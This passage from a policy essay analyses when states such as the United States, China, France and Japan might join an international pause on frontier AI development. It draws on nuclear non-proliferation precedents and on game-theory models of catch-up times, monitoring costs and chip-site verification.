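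States with some capacity, such as France, Japan or Britain, are in a position more like Italy's in 1969. They have companies and researchers to protect but rely heavily on foreign chips. They would probably sign fairly early and ratify later, after seeing the inspection rules and what comparable countries do. Several would bargain for a council seat or for exemptions, which the draft allows for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. They would have some leverage, since a pause confined to the United States and China would probably let the next competitor catch up within a couple of years, according to Scher and colleagues. If the nuclear cases are a guide, their delay would end when suppliers agreed to sell chips only to states that had ratified.

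The closest pursuer has a harder choice. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a freeze would leave China in second place. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if *σ* is 0.1 and the leader would win 73 per cent of the time when both sides make the same choice, the leader will join a mutual pause once *C* exceeds 0.4, but the pursuer only once it exceeds 2.8. By their formulas, a mutual pause between equals needs a *C* of only 1.6 at this level of uncertainty. A moderate gap therefore makes a pause harder to achieve, although Roussel and colleagues describe the temptation to race as strongest between equals.

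China would probably not join before the United States. It could support limits in principle for years while insisting that they bind American companies equally and that Washington relax its controls on chip exports. If it did join, it would most likely do so together with the United States. If China joined while American companies were still free to develop frontier AI, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

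The leader would give up the most by joining and currently has the least interest in doing so. It could gain assurance that its pursuer had stopped too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how long such assurance might last. A pursuer six months behind gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the pursuer has less and less to learn, so a secret programme needs twelve months to catch up rather than six. But if both sides keep adding computers during the pause, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

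Inspectors must therefore detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on, and monitoring becomes more expensive. In Gan's example, both governments still gain from cooperating until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. These dates depend on invented values for winning, surviving and losing, and on the assumption that even a temporary Chinese lead would matter. In the same simulation, however, the United States would restart after 36 months and still reach the final milestone first.

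Finke's five-year term would run well past all these dates. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this because its council could cap annual production of AI chips, slowing the growth in computing power that shortens the catch-up time.

The United States would be most likely to join after an incident that made losing control of AI seem much more probable, or after a demonstration that inspectors could detect Chinese cheating in time. A shrinking lead could make it more or less willing to join. It would have a smaller advantage to give up, but Gan finds that a pursuer with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and that deterring that pursuer would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

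### Joining early or waiting

The argument for joining early depends mainly on the possibility of a shared and permanent loss. A state that joins too soon may forgo years of economic growth, but it can resume development if it has a workable way to withdraw. If it joins too late, the dangerous model may already exist, or the machines that inspectors must look for may be too small to find. If a pause also becomes less useful with time, late members give up about as much for less safety. A government need not think catastrophe likely to have reason to join early, since an added risk of 0.3 per cent was enough in the reworked example.

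A government that prefers to wait can reply that early membership is valuable only if the agreement works. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and better training methods can get round limits on it. Inspectors also lack secure devices for monitoring chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop them, and until then inspections would rely on people at the sites. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the draft's restrictions on research and its tracking of researchers could help an authoritarian government. If an agreement collapsed after several years, the computers built in the meantime could allow a sudden burst of development.

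Some doubt that limiting AI capabilities is the right aim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channeling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it, and that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. A government that agreed could cooperate on safety now without yet deciding whether to join a treaty.

These objections are good reasons to negotiate better terms, but weaker reasons for open-ended delay. A government waiting for better inspections could help develop them and say what standard it would accept. Joining first would be much less dangerous for the United States and China if the agreement took effect only when both had ratified it. Either could then block it, as India could block the test ban, but a pause without one of them would probably fail anyway. Once both had joined, most other states would gain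 little by waiting.

### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes that the NPT restrained, and could close them by order, as de Klerk did. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that joined an AI agreement would have to compel them to comply, and the companies might know more than its officials about what their models could do. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the danger had passed. Parliaments and courts would probably delay ratification more often than they did for the NPT.

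AI is also worth far more to an economy than nuclear weapons are. Italy and Japan could give up nuclear weapons and keep their nuclear power stations, and membership helped them buy fuel. The draft would let members keep using existing models, but they would lose the income from better ones. The ozone treaty is a closer comparison because it also restricted commercially valuable products, though its members could replace the banned chemicals at a known and fairly modest cost.

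Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons in some ways and easier in others. Anyone can copy a trained model, unlike a warhead, and a few researchers could improve a training method without unusual equipment. But large data centres are hard to hide, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips but might find it quite difficult to locate sites with fewer than 100. Inspectors could therefore watch today's largest projects fairly well but would struggle if future methods needed much less computing power.

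States may also have less time to delay joining an AI agreement than they had with the NPT. France and China stayed outside the NPT for about 24 years without ending the chance of an effective treaty. In Gan's models, the time available for a useful pause is a matter of months. Even if the models underestimate that time by a factor of five, a delay as long as Japan's eight years could outlast the period in which an agreement would help.

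The nuclear record contains few independent cases. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified within about fourteen months of one another, after the same Indian test and under pressure from some of the same suppliers. Their behaviour makes it plausible that chip exporters could hasten ratification by states that depend on them. It is much weaker evidence about the United States and China, because no supplier had similar leverage over the two superpowers that wrote the NPT.
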